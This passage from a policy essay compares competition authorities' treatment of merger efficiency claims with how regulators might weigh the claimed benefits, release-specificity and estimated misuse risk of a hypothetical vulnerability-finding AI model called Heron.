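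The first real test came in the early 2000s, when Superior Propane wanted to merge with ICG Propane, its main competitor. García Pabón describes the deal as a merger to monopoly. The Tribunal accepted savings of about 29 million Canadian dollars a year and put the deadweight loss at about 3 million, so the merger was easily worth allowing on those figures.

The figures left out the extra money that customers would pay the merged company through higher prices, estimated at about 40 million dollars a year. The Bureau successfully argued on appeal that the Tribunal had been wrong to ignore this transfer. Counting all of it as harm would have brought the total harm to 43 million, more than the 29 million in gains, and the merger would have failed. To pass, the merger needed less than about two thirds of the transfer, or (29 − 3) / 40, to count as harm. When the case came back, the Tribunal counted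 only the "socially adverse" part, meaning the part paid by the poorest customers. That was well below two thirds, so the Tribunal allowed the merger again.

The experts could have agreed on every number in this case and still disagreed about the outcome, because more evidence about the propane market could not have settled how much weight the Tribunal or the appeal judges should give the transfer.

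A different problem arose in Tervita (2015), which concerned a merger to monopoly in waste disposal. The Tribunal had found only marginal savings, but the Bureau had not estimated the deadweight loss in money. The Supreme Court of Canada held that harm the Bureau could have quantified, but had not, must be given zero weight. Even marginal savings were therefore enough, and the Court let the merger stand.

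The Court's rule has some merit. Firms must quantify their savings, so it seems fair to ask the regulator to quantify the harms, and a firm can't easily rebut a harm that nobody has measured. But treating an unmeasured harm as zero is itself an estimate, and usually the least plausible one. It also favors the side whose effects are easier to count, which is a serious defect in any test for AI releases, where the worst harms are the hardest to measure.

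After Superior Propane, firms raised the defence in almost every litigated merger. García Pabón reports that they sometimes succeeded with savings that brought only private gains. The Bureau's cases became slower and more complex because it had to answer each claim with its own figures. Critics argued that the defence had failed by its own standard, since the mergers it allowed had made Canadian industries more concentrated without making the firms more competitive abroad. Parliament repealed the defence in December 2023. The Tribunal may still consider savings among other factors relevant to competition, but it no longer has to allow a harmful merger when the savings exceed the harm.

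García Pabón takes Canada as a warning against lowering the standard of proof for savings, but the evidence supports a slightly narrower warning. Canada combined several unusual features: a statute that made savings a complete defence, a tribunal that mostly ignored transfers from customers, and a rule that put the burden of measuring harm on the regulator. Tervita is mainly evidence against the last of these. A country could accept less certain evidence of savings without counting unmeasured harm as zero.

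Still, Canada shows that the success rate depends on the rules, since firms elsewhere presumably have similar savings but their efficiency claims fail.

### Are the standards too high, or the judges hostile?

Merging firms and their advisers usually blame the standard of proof. ERT (2026), a lobby group for large European industrial companies, has proposed changing both the legal criteria for savings and the proof required. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, refers to a long-standing complaint that the EU applies a "double standard", accepting forecasts of harm more readily than forecasts of benefit.

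García Pabón disagrees, arguing that authorities must also prove harm with robust evidence and show that the merger would cause it. The two standards look similar on paper, but an authority comparing two uncertain forecasts can treat them differently in practice, particularly if it thinks that wrongly allowing a merger is worse than wrongly blocking one. García Pabón acknowledges that authorities lean this way in doubtful cases.

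García Pabón finds more successful efficiency claims in EU cases about agreements between competitors than in merger cases. Competitors whose agreement restricts competition, for example an agreement to carry out research together, may defend it by showing that it brings benefits. The conditions are much like those for mergers: a real improvement, a fair share for consumers and no less restrictive way to achieve it. The tests can therefore be passed, although agreements may be easier to defend because the parties remain separate companies.

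Some evidence supports the charge that officials are hostile to efficiency claims. Their guidelines often give examples of rejected claims but few of accepted ones. The EU's 2004 guidelines called it "highly unlikely" that savings could justify a merger that would create a near-monopoly. At the Federal Trade Commission, lawyers and economists differed widely in how they judged claims, so a claim's chances depended partly on who read it.

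Hostile officials would be expected to reject most claims, but the Commission's staff left most of them open. It is also reasonable to be sceptical of savings in concentrated markets, where most disputes arise. A firm that already dominates its market is often large enough to produce cheaply, so it has less to gain from growing. It also has less reason to pass any savings on to customers. When Ryanair tried to buy Aer Lingus, the EU's General Court observed that the merged airline would be close to a monopoly on some routes. The court thought that even if all the savings came about, the airline would profit more from keeping them than from cutting fares.

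### Do firms bring good evidence?

Ryanair also lost because its evidence was poor. The Commission concluded, and the General Court agreed, that the airline had prepared its estimates specifically to justify the merger, that they did not reflect how it normally ran its business, and that they contained mistaken assumptions.

Many firms offer even less. Copenhagen Economics' *Efficiency defence 2.0* says that merger notifications often allude to benefits but that relatively few firms have presented any significant evidence for them. Copenhagen Economics is a consultancy and would presumably like firms to commission more such evidence. But American firms also made poorly supported claims, including 23 that Coate and Heimert classed as so general that nobody could tell what kind of cost the merger would reduce. The lawyers rejected 12 of these, and the economists accepted none of the 11 they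 discussed.

Specific claims were accepted more often, even when they concerned the future. The economists accepted 21 of 49 claims about what Coate and Heimert call dynamic efficiencies, and the lawyers accepted 5 of 22. This was the economists' highest acceptance rate for any category, and the lawyers' highest for any category with more than a handful of claims. This broad category includes new products, closer links with suppliers and a greater ability to challenge a dominant competitor. Claims of plain savings on research costs were accepted less often. Brazil's authority, by contrast, has rejected every dynamic efficiency that merging firms have claimed, each time because it thought the firms could have achieved the gain without the merger.

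Firms have several reasons for bringing so little evidence, and some of them have nothing to do with whether the savings are real:

- To calculate a joint saving, the two companies must show each other confidential information, which is risky while they are still competitors and may never merge.
- The saving may consist of job cuts that the managers would prefer not to describe in front of the unions.
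- The argument can undermine the rest of the case. A firm that says new competitors could easily enter the market will struggle to explain why it couldn't expand in that market on its own.
- To argue that benefits outweigh the harm is to suggest that there is harm.

Past failures also discourage new attempts. If lawyers tell their clients that authorities never accept claims of savings, the clients will spend their money on other arguments, and the few claims they do make will be thin and get rejected too. This makes it hard to tell whether claims fail because the evidence is weak or because the standards are high, since each helps to produce the other. An authority can encourage better claims without lowering its standards by publishing examples of claims it has accepted and explaining what evidence was convincing.

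### Do the promised gains arrive?

If most of the savings promised in mergers never appear, authorities are right to reject most efficiency claims. Researchers have studied completed mergers to see whether the savings appeared.

Some studies compare prices and quality before and after a merger. García Pabón summarises a 2015 review by the economist John Kwoka of nearly 50 such studies, covering hospitals, airlines, media and other American industries. Kwoka found that most of the mergers had harmed competition, usually by raising prices. Reviews by Hovenkamp in 2017 and the economist Nancy Rose in 2020 reached similar conclusions. Rose found significant reason to doubt that savings large enough to overcome the harm are widespread.

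Other studies try to measure efficiency directly, using company accounts or estimates of how much a firm produces from given inputs. Overall, they find no statistically significant gain in productivity from mergers. Where gains did appear, they were typically short-lived, and it was often unclear whether the merger had caused them. For example, a firm will look more efficient when rising demand makes its factory busier, whether or not it has merged.

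Newer European work also covers innovation. The European Commission (2026) published a study by Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs of how the mergers it had reviewed affected innovation and markups (the gap between a firm's prices and its costs). In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, a post on the blog of the European consumer organisation BEUC, Barbini and Renié (2026) state that mergers have on average led to less innovation and higher markups.

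A higher markup doesn't prove that a merger failed to cut costs. Suppose a firm sells a product for 110 dollars that costs 100 to make. If the cost falls to 90 after a merger and the price stays the same, the markup doubles, but customers receive none of the saving. The efficiency claim then fails under a consumer standard but succeeds under Williamson's. Studies of prices have the same limitation, so they are better evidence against the claim that customers benefit than against the claim that costs fall.

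Results also vary a good deal around the averages. An average of no gain can include large gains from some mergers and losses from others, and an authority has to decide on each merger individually. García Pabón notes that most of the studies are American and that many cover mergers reviewed more than ten years ago. Research on savings is also much less developed than research on harm. According to a 2021 survey by the economists John Asker and Volker Nocke, little is known about how savings arise, how large they are or whether firms needed to merge to get them.

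Even so, the evidence is strong enough to justify putting the burden of proof on the firms. If most harmful mergers had brought customers large savings, some sign of those savings should have appeared in prices.

### The cases that never reach a dispute

All the success rates so far describe a small and unusual group of mergers. García Pabón reports that authorities clear 93.3 per cent of the deals they review each year. *Assessing EU Merger Control through Compensating Efficiencies* (Affeldt, Duso and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 1990 and 2014 the European Commission cleared 94 per cent of mergers without conditions, attached conditions to 6 per cent and blocked fewer than half a per cent. The figures are similar for the past ten years, in which the Commission approved more than 99 per cent of mergers, and 95 per cent without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU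 merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). In the United States, only 3.1 per cent of mergers between 2003 and 2012 received a second request.

When an authority clears a merger quickly, it rarely makes a finding about savings. It implicitly assumes that any benefits outweigh any loss of competition. Studies of efficiency claims never include these mergers, even though most of the mergers with large savings may be among them. In-depth reviews cover the remaining mergers, where the harm looks serious and the savings do not obviously make up for it. Claims would often fail in these reviews even if officials were perfectly fair and savings were common across the economy.

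A made-up example shows how much this selection can distort the figures. Two authorities each receive the same 100 mergers that threaten competition, and in 30 of them the savings outweigh the harm. The first authority investigates all 100 in depth and accepts the savings in those 30, a success rate of 30 per cent. The second asks about savings at the start and clears 25 of the 30 good mergers without an in-depth investigation. It then investigates the remaining 75 in depth and accepts the savings in 5, a success rate of less than 7 per cent. Both authorities allow the same 30 mergers and block the other 70, but the second looks far more hostile to savings.

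Firms also do some of the selecting. A company with a strong claim may find it quicker to sell a factory or two and settle, as two thirds of the firms in Coate and Heimert's sample did. Others withdraw when they see the authority is unconvinced, or never propose the merger because their lawyers advise against it. Coate and Heimert left out deals the firms withdrew before the staff made a final recommendation, and investigations the Commission closed after a quick look. These cases probably include some of the weakest and some of the strongest claims.

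A low success rate therefore can't show that mergers rarely bring savings or that authorities are biased against them. To establish bias, a researcher would have to know what would have happened if the blocked mergers had gone ahead. Kwoka concluded that the American agencies had wrongly blocked few mergers compared with the number they had wrongly allowed. Researchers can observe the results of mergers that were allowed, but to judge whether a merger was wrongly blocked, they have to estimate savings that were never made.

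The rate does show that once an authority has decided a merger is probably harmful, evidence of benefits almost never changes its mind. Officials do most of the effective weighing earlier, when they decide which mergers to worry about, and they do it with much less evidence and usually without writing down their reasons. A formal balancing stage at the end of the process may therefore decide very little, even though it looks like the most important part of the system.

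Weak evidence and selection are the best-supported explanations, and either could produce a low success rate even if officials weren't prejudiced. Standards clearly matter too, as Canada showed when it changed them. Officials' hostility is the hardest explanation to test. The disagreement between the Federal Trade Commission's lawyers and economists suggests that attitudes affect how individual claims are judged, but it doesn't show which group was right.

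### The EU's new guidelines

The European Commission has decided to give benefits a larger role in merger review. On 7 December 2026 it announced that it had adopted new merger guidelines, which replace those of 2004 and 2008. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that they will apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027.

The European Commission published its draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* on 30 April and invited comments until 26 June (European Commission, 2026). In the draft, the Commission wrote that the approach to balancing a merger's effects "needs to be re-examined" because industrial scale, innovation and secure supplies had become more important, and that a degree of consolidation could help with all three.

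The draft's main new idea was a "theory of benefit". Competition authorities have long built their cases around a theory of harm, an account of how a particular merger would damage competition. A theory of benefit is an account of how it would help. *Europe's new draft merger guidelines* (2026), by the Dutch law firm De Brauw, calls this the draft's most consequential change, because both theories would be part of the review from the beginning. Under the older approach, the Commission identified the harm and the firms then tried to offset it. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU merger guidelines formalising a decade of enforcement practice*, the firms would instead develop their argument in parallel with the Commission's analysis. *Proposed Merger Guidelines Signal an Evolution in EU Merger Control*, by the law firm Dechert, counts 15 pages on efficiencies in the draft, up from two.

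The draft also addressed the complaint about a double standard. As the International Center for Law & Economics points out, benefits were to be shown with "an equivalent degree of likelihood over time" as the harms they offset. This could change the outcome of a case. Suppose a merger has a 60 per cent chance of costing customers 10 million euros and a 60 per cent chance of bringing them improvements worth 15 million. An authority that counts likely harms but only near-certain benefits will weigh an expected loss of 6 million against no benefit, and block the merger. If it treated the two forecasts alike, it would weigh that loss against an expected gain of 9 million and allow the merger.

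Under the draft, firms would still have to show that a benefit is verifiable, depends on the merger and reaches consumers, whether it is a long-term gain from innovation or an immediate cost saving. The adopted guidelines also offer detailed guidance on gains from innovation and investment "whose benefits may take longer to materialise", as EUbusiness puts it. Such guidelines bind the Commission but not the EU's courts, which may interpret the merger regulation differently.

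Some doubted that more balancing was a good idea. García Pabón had concluded in 2025 that the tests and standards should stay as they were, which would keep successful claims exceptional. The International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the equal treatment of harms and benefits but worried that the draft pursued too many goals, including competitiveness and secure supply chains, and would make decisions harder to predict. Dechert noted that the draft recognised benefits to society at large, which might help mergers in concentrated industries. An authority that accepts more kinds of benefit will more often have to compare things that have no common unit, as the Canadian Tribunal did when it decided how much a poor household's propane bill should count.

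The success rate will be a poor guide to whether the new approach works. If firms present good evidence at the start and the Commission clears their mergers early, the claims left for in-depth review will be the doubtful ones, and the recorded rate could fall just as benefits begin to matter more. It would be more informative to check, a few years after approval, whether customers received what the firms had promised.

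## What a developer would have to prove about benefits

Heron, the invented model that finds software flaws, was assumed to have first-year benefits of 4 billion dollars. A real authority would see that figure as a claim in the developer's application and would have to decide how much of it to believe. Suppose the developer claims that Heron will find 24,000 flaws and that repairing each one will prevent an average of 100,000 dollars in losses, for a total of 2.4 billion. The developer attributes the other 1.6 billion to Heron doubling the output of 20,000 programmers, with the extra work worth 80,000 dollars per programmer.

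A competition authority would ask whether it can verify these gains, whether the firms could get them without merging, and whether they reach the customers the merger might harm. For an AI model, the second question becomes whether the benefit is release-specific, meaning it would not arise without this release, in this form, at this time. The third becomes whether the benefit reaches the people who bear the risk, many of whom will never use the model.

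At least one developer, Anthropic, has promised that the risk reports it publishes under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, will give its reasoning on whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. Giving this reasoning is a good deal easier than having to prove that the benefits justify the risks.

### Revenue and social gain

A developer's own revenue is the easiest benefit for it to document and the easiest to miscount. Suppose an employer pays 30 dollars for work by Heron that saves 100 dollars of labour, and the computing costs the developer 20 dollars. The employer is 70 dollars better off and the developer 10, so society gains 80. A developer that adds its 30 dollars of revenue to the 100 dollars of saved labour in its application counts the 30 dollars twice. If the employer switched from a rival's equally good model,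 society gains almost nothing, although Heron's developer earns the same 30 dollars.

An AI company's revenue can also grow much faster than its customers' output. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from 42 to 856 dollars per developer per month. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) per developer rose to only about 1.7 times its starting level, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

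Revenue is still some evidence of value, because customers seldom keep paying for a tool that is worth less to them than it costs. But it doesn't reflect the benefit to people who don't pay. For example, a hospital that installs a repaired version of free software pays nothing to the company whose model found the flaw.

### From flaws found to flaws repaired

The best public record for checking Heron's first claim comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic has offered its Mythos model to selected organisations since April 2026. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for 2 November:

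| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Heron's claim is about prevented losses, which depend on the last row, though a developer would naturally quote the first. Even the last row overstates the benefit, because a repair protects only the people who install it.

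VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reports an even lower number in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 findings that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September, while the total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000. Another 4,866 were with maintainers and not yet fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

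Of the two totals for repairs, 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed", while 629 counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). The larger number is the better measure of benefit. Neither includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and repaired in their own products, so an authority that relied on the public ledger alone would undercount repairs. It would have to ask the partners for their records.

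Some of the findings are also worth less than they appear. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. That rate also includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity. This is a small sample from one project, but Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model rated 91.5 per cent of findings critical or high, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. If Heron's developer based its average of 100,000 dollars per flaw on the model's own ratings, the average is probably too high.

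VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that repairing the rest prevented very little, or that early repair stopped attackers from using them. To find out which, somebody would have to compare them with similar flaws that went unrepaired for longer.

The number of repairs is low partly because repairs take time and the ledger more than doubled between September and November. Another reason is limited human capacity. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its disclosures, and it has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. Where the people who fix flaws are already behind, a model that finds flaws faster mostly adds to their backlog.

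Maintainers have so far repaired about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic has reported. Heron's paying customers would mostly be repairing their own software, so the authority might assume that 30 per cent of flaws would be repaired in the first year. That gives 7,200 repairs, worth 720 million dollars instead of 2.4 billion.

### From code written to software used

The company that He and colleagues studied reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the earlier rate. A developer could truthfully quote that figure in an application.

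But it doesn't measure the effect of AI, because other things changed at the company over the same period. To isolate that effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a rise of 1.46 times. Two alternative statistical methods gave rises of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level, although He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it didn't limit how much AI its developers could use.

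The average combines very different results for new and old code. In repositories created since 2022, output rose by 44 per cent when a developer adopted AI. In older ones it rose by 12 per cent, which was not clearly different from zero. The extra code also doubled the load on each reviewer, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The company did not have to reverse changes more often, but He and colleagues state that their checks do not show what the added code was worth.

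Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, went further and examined whether the extra code led to more finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that carry out a task alone. Developers who used all three made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

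The decline is even steeper for agents that work alongside the programmer. Lines of code rose by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Because 0.25 is close to zero, a great deal of extra code adds little unless people also do more work.

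They then looked at four large app marketplaces and found that new apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. An applicant could therefore claim a benefit of 741 per cent or no benefit from the same tools, depending on where it chose to measure.

For Heron, an authority might accept the 46 per cent increase from He and colleagues instead of the doubling, which would cut the claim from 1.6 billion dollars to 736 million. This would still be lenient, because it values each additional change as highly as those the programmers were already making.

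### Would the benefit arrive anyway?

A benefit can be real, large and well documented and still give no reason to approve a particular release. The clearest example comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla found and fixed 22 security flaws with an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. It then fixed 271 with an early version of Mythos, according to its own account, which Schneier quotes in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

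This is a better comparison than most merging firms could offer, because the same organisation used both models on the same product, though the effort may have differed. Expert Insights' *Claude's Mythos Model Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the official advisory credits Claude with only three individually listed flaws. The figure of 271 could still be right, because software makers often fix a flaw without publishing a separate notice. The evidence that the older model was a poor substitute is fairly strong.

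But Mozilla had Mythos through Glasswing, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* notes, so all 271 repairs happened without a general release. The same is true of the results in Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, where Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release and Oracle repaired flaws several times faster than before. These results show that Mythos was useful, but they are weak evidence for selling it to everyone, because they were achieved under restricted access.

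To justify a general release, Heron's developer would have to show what benefits it would bring outside such a programme. Its best argument concerns defenders whom nobody would think to invite, such as a regional hospital or a small company that makes clinic software. The authority would then ask whether it could widen the programme instead. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its security programmes into three tiers of access in October 2026. It also began to offer maintainers scans on request, which give them the findings without the model. Vetting takes time and will miss some deserving users, and the benefit to those users is the part of the developer's claim that depends on a general release.

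Other companies' models may provide the same benefit. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis when given the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Fort's company, AISLE, sells AI security tools and gains if buyers believe this. An essay replying to such sceptics, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, objects that the small models were given a great deal of help, including being told which parts of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Finding a flaw in a whole program is much harder than recognising one in a marked passage. But AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), so a system that experts build around weaker models can evidently find some flaws without that help.

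Substitutes also improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models it tested in 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, much of what Heron offers defenders is a head start of about half a year. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match Mythos's recent jump.

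The authority has to measure risk against the same baseline it chooses for benefits. A developer may want to argue that Heron's marginal risk is low because attackers already have comparable tools, and also that defenders badly need Heron because nothing comparable exists. Both claims can be true only if attackers and defenders have access to different tools or can do different things with them, and the developer should have to explain the difference.

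The programming claim faces the same test, but the evidence is less decisive. Three new Anthropic models came out while He and colleagues were collecting data, in September and November 2025 and February 2026. AI users did not gain significantly more than non-users after any of them. The estimates are imprecise, because by the end only 36 developers were working without AI, and they miss any improvement that reached everyone at once. Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of AI tools tracked the timing of major model launches. Their rounded figures, however, suggest that autocomplete and the agents that work alongside people account for nearly all of the 30 per cent rise in releases, so the newest generation explains little of it. A developer could probably show that a new kind of tool improves on its predecessors, but would struggle to show a gain from a somewhat better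 model inside the same tool.

Suppose the authority decides that restricted access and existing tools would deliver two thirds of Heron's repairs anyway, and that older models would deliver three quarters of the programming gain. In millions of dollars, the application now looks like this:

| Benefit | Claimed | Verified | Release-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws repaired | 2,400 | 720 | 240 |
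| Programming | 1,600 | 736 | 184 |
| Total | 4,000 | 1,456 | 424 |

The fractions are invented, and another authority could defend different ones. But the discounts multiply, so a few moderate-looking ones can remove nine tenths of a claim. Heron's expected harm was 2 billion dollars, so the claimed benefits would justify the release but the proven ones would not.

### Who receives the benefit

Most merger regimes require the gains to reach customers in the affected market. With Heron, the people at risk are those who depend on software that an attacker might break into, such as a hospital's patients. Repairs to that software can benefit them. The 184 million dollars from faster programming goes to software companies, their customers and Heron's developer, and doesn't help a patient whose operation was delayed by an attack.

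An authority that applied the merger rule strictly would therefore count only the 240 million dollars from repairs, and only the part that protects people who would otherwise be exposed. A bank that uses Heron to secure its private systems makes its own customers safer but leaves the hospital as vulnerable as before. A total welfare standard would count all 424 million. The choice of standard matters more here than in most mergers because the patients had no dealings with Heron's developer, while a bank's customers can change banks.

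Some of the burden also falls on outsiders. According to Poireault, Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Those maintainers then have to sort real flaws from false ones. Curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity in October because it was receiving so many from all sources. The application should count the hours that maintainers spend on false reports against the benefits, although Heron's developer doesn't do that work.

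The developer could improve its case by promising to pay for work that would help deliver the benefits. British regulators approved the Vodafone and Three merger after the companies bound themselves to build the network they had forecast. Heron's developer could likewise commit to checking every finding before reporting it and to funding repairs in widely used free software. An authority can verify whether the developer keeps these commitments, and the money would go to the stage with the longest backlog.

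### What strict proof would miss

A model like Heron has thousands of uses, and its developer can foresee only some of them. Anthropic did not justify Mythos by its use against wire fraud, but says the model helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. No application would have listed that benefit. And if a million people each save an hour a month, the total benefit may be very large, but none of them will report it to a regulator.

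The usual reason for putting the burden of proof on the applicant is weaker for AI developers. Merging firms carry that burden because they know their own factories and accounts. An AI developer knows how much its customers use a model but often knows little about the results. The evidence is scattered among the users, and some of it doesn't exist yet.

Benefits also arrive late, so a study done too early can miss them. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output, and most of the gain came from accumulated use. They note that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps went unused because they were poor or because people take time to discover them. Their data also leave out the software that companies write for internal use,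 so the study can miss benefits from that software.

The test for release-specific benefits has another weakness when each release improves only slightly on the last. Suppose each of ten successive models raises a programmer's useful output by 3 per cent, too little for any study to detect. An authority that demands proof of each model's added benefit would reject all ten, although together they would have raised output by 34 per cent. The three launches that showed no significant extra gain at one company could be part of such a sequence.

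So a rule that gives unproven benefits no weight would consistently undercount them. The Canadian court in *Tervita* made the same mistake about harm, giving no weight to harm that nobody had measured. A better rule would let the developer offer a range and would accept the record of earlier models as evidence for the next one. But the authority can't credit Heron with uses that nobody has imagined unless it also counts misuses that nobody has imagined. The model's generality makes both benefits and harms hard to list, and how far they offset each other is a guess.

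### Delay as a benefit claim

Developers can also argue that the public loses a model's benefits, whatever they are, for as long as the review lasts. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues against any approval regime partly on these grounds. Castro notes that AI development cycles often last months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A review of that length would amount to a ban, since the model would be obsolete before anyone could buy it.

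Few people propose anything so slow for AI. If every model reaches the public two months late, the best model available at any time is the one that would otherwise have been available two months earlier. Suppose the annual value of the best available model grows by 1.2 billion dollars each year. A permanent two-month lag then costs 1.2 × 2/12, or 0.2 billion dollars a year. That cost depends on how much better each model is than the last, so to show that waiting for Heron costs much, its developer would have to show that Heron improves much on its predecessor.

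Delay harms defenders most. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, defenders have about that long to use the closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A two-month review would use up 29 to 50 per cent of that time. The developer can avoid most of this loss by giving defenders restricted access during the review, so the loss is a much better argument for a staged release than for an immediate general one.

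Castro also expects foreign developers to keep releasing models while American ones wait. If they do, users would still get some of the benefit through a competitor's product, and the loss would fall mainly on the American company. A government may have good reasons to care about that loss, but a developer that proved it would not have shown that the public would go without the benefit.

Uncertainty may do more damage than the wait, because a company can plan around a fixed 30-day review more easily than around one that might last a week or a year. Castro fears that officials would use their discretion over a review's length politically, and says the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up the company's commercial models. A preference for one company over another would be easiest to hide in the weighing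 of benefits, because an official can cite a test result to explain why Heron is dangerous, but no test shows what its benefits are worth.

### Where the merger comparison breaks down

Most merger regimes accept a saving only if it cancels the harm the merger would cause. Most of Heron's benefits can't cancel the harm it might cause, because faster programming doesn't restore a hospital's records or revive a patient. Only the repairs reduce the same danger. For the other benefits, the authority has to decide whether gains to some people justify a risk of harm to others that may be irreversible.

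Competition authorities can also use market shares to identify suspect mergers with little effort, but no comparable number exists for an AI release. A developer's market share doesn't show whether its model can break into a network. Without some other trigger, an AI regulator would have to demand proof of benefits for every release, including harmless ones, or let officials choose their targets by instinct. In *Baker Hughes*, the government had to make a case for harm before the companies had to answer it. An AI regulator could follow the same order by asking for evidence of benefits only after a test has found a dangerous ability.

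AI releases also follow one another quickly. A merger happens once, and economists can study its effects for years. The company that He and colleagues observed saw three major model launches in six months. Two more models had replaced the first before anyone could measure its effects.

But frequent releases also give an AI regulator some evidence that a competition authority lacks. A developer can give Heron to 50 organisations for two months and count the repairs, whereas two companies cannot test a merger on a small scale. The same few developers will also apply again soon. If Heron's developer forecast 24,000 repairs and its customers made 7,200, the regulator can start from 30 per cent of the benefit the company claims for its next model, provided that someone recorded the forecast and later counted the repairs.

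## How the risk of a release is estimated

So far we have assumed that Heron has a 2 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would do 100 billion dollars of harm. An authority reviewing a real model would have to estimate that chance itself, because no test measures it. A test can show that Heron takes control of eight out of ten simulated company networks. To turn that result into an expected loss, someone has to estimate how many groups would misuse the model, how often the safeguards would stop them, how much the model would help the groups that got past the safeguards, and how much damage those groups would do.

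### The chain as a product

For deliberate misuse, these estimates multiply:

expected added harm = groups that try × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success × harm per successful attack

The test result helps to estimate the added chance of success, which is a group's chance with Heron minus its chance with the tools it already has. If a criminal group has a 0.3 per cent chance of bringing down a national payment system with its existing tools and a 0.8 per cent chance with Heron, the added chance is 0.5 percentage points.

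Nobody knows any of these figures exactly, so the authority might write down a central estimate and a range for each, covering one year:

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 2.5% | 10% | 40% |
| Added chance of success (percentage points) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harm per successful attack | $25 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion |
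| Expected added harm | $8 million | $2 billion | $512 billion |

In the central column, four groups get to use Heron, and each group's yearly chance of a successful attack rises by 0.5 percentage points. Together that makes 0.02 extra successful attacks a year. At 100 billion dollars per attack, this gives the 2 billion dollars of expected harm assumed so far.

In every row of estimates, the low figure is a quarter of the central one and the high figure is four times the central one. Those ranges are fairly narrow for questions such as how many criminal groups will try something next year. But when the four estimates are multiplied together, the result can be 256 times above or below the central figure, so it runs from $8 million to $512 billion.

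The true figure is unlikely to lie at either end, because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure, the errors are unrelated, and each factor follows a lognormal distribution, in which double the central figure is as likely as half of it. The errors then partly cancel, and the 90 per cent range for the product extends by a factor of 4^√4, or 16, in each direction, which is still 125 million to 32 billion dollars. But the errors are probably related, because if Heron is more capable than the tests suggest, more groups will want it and each will do better with it.

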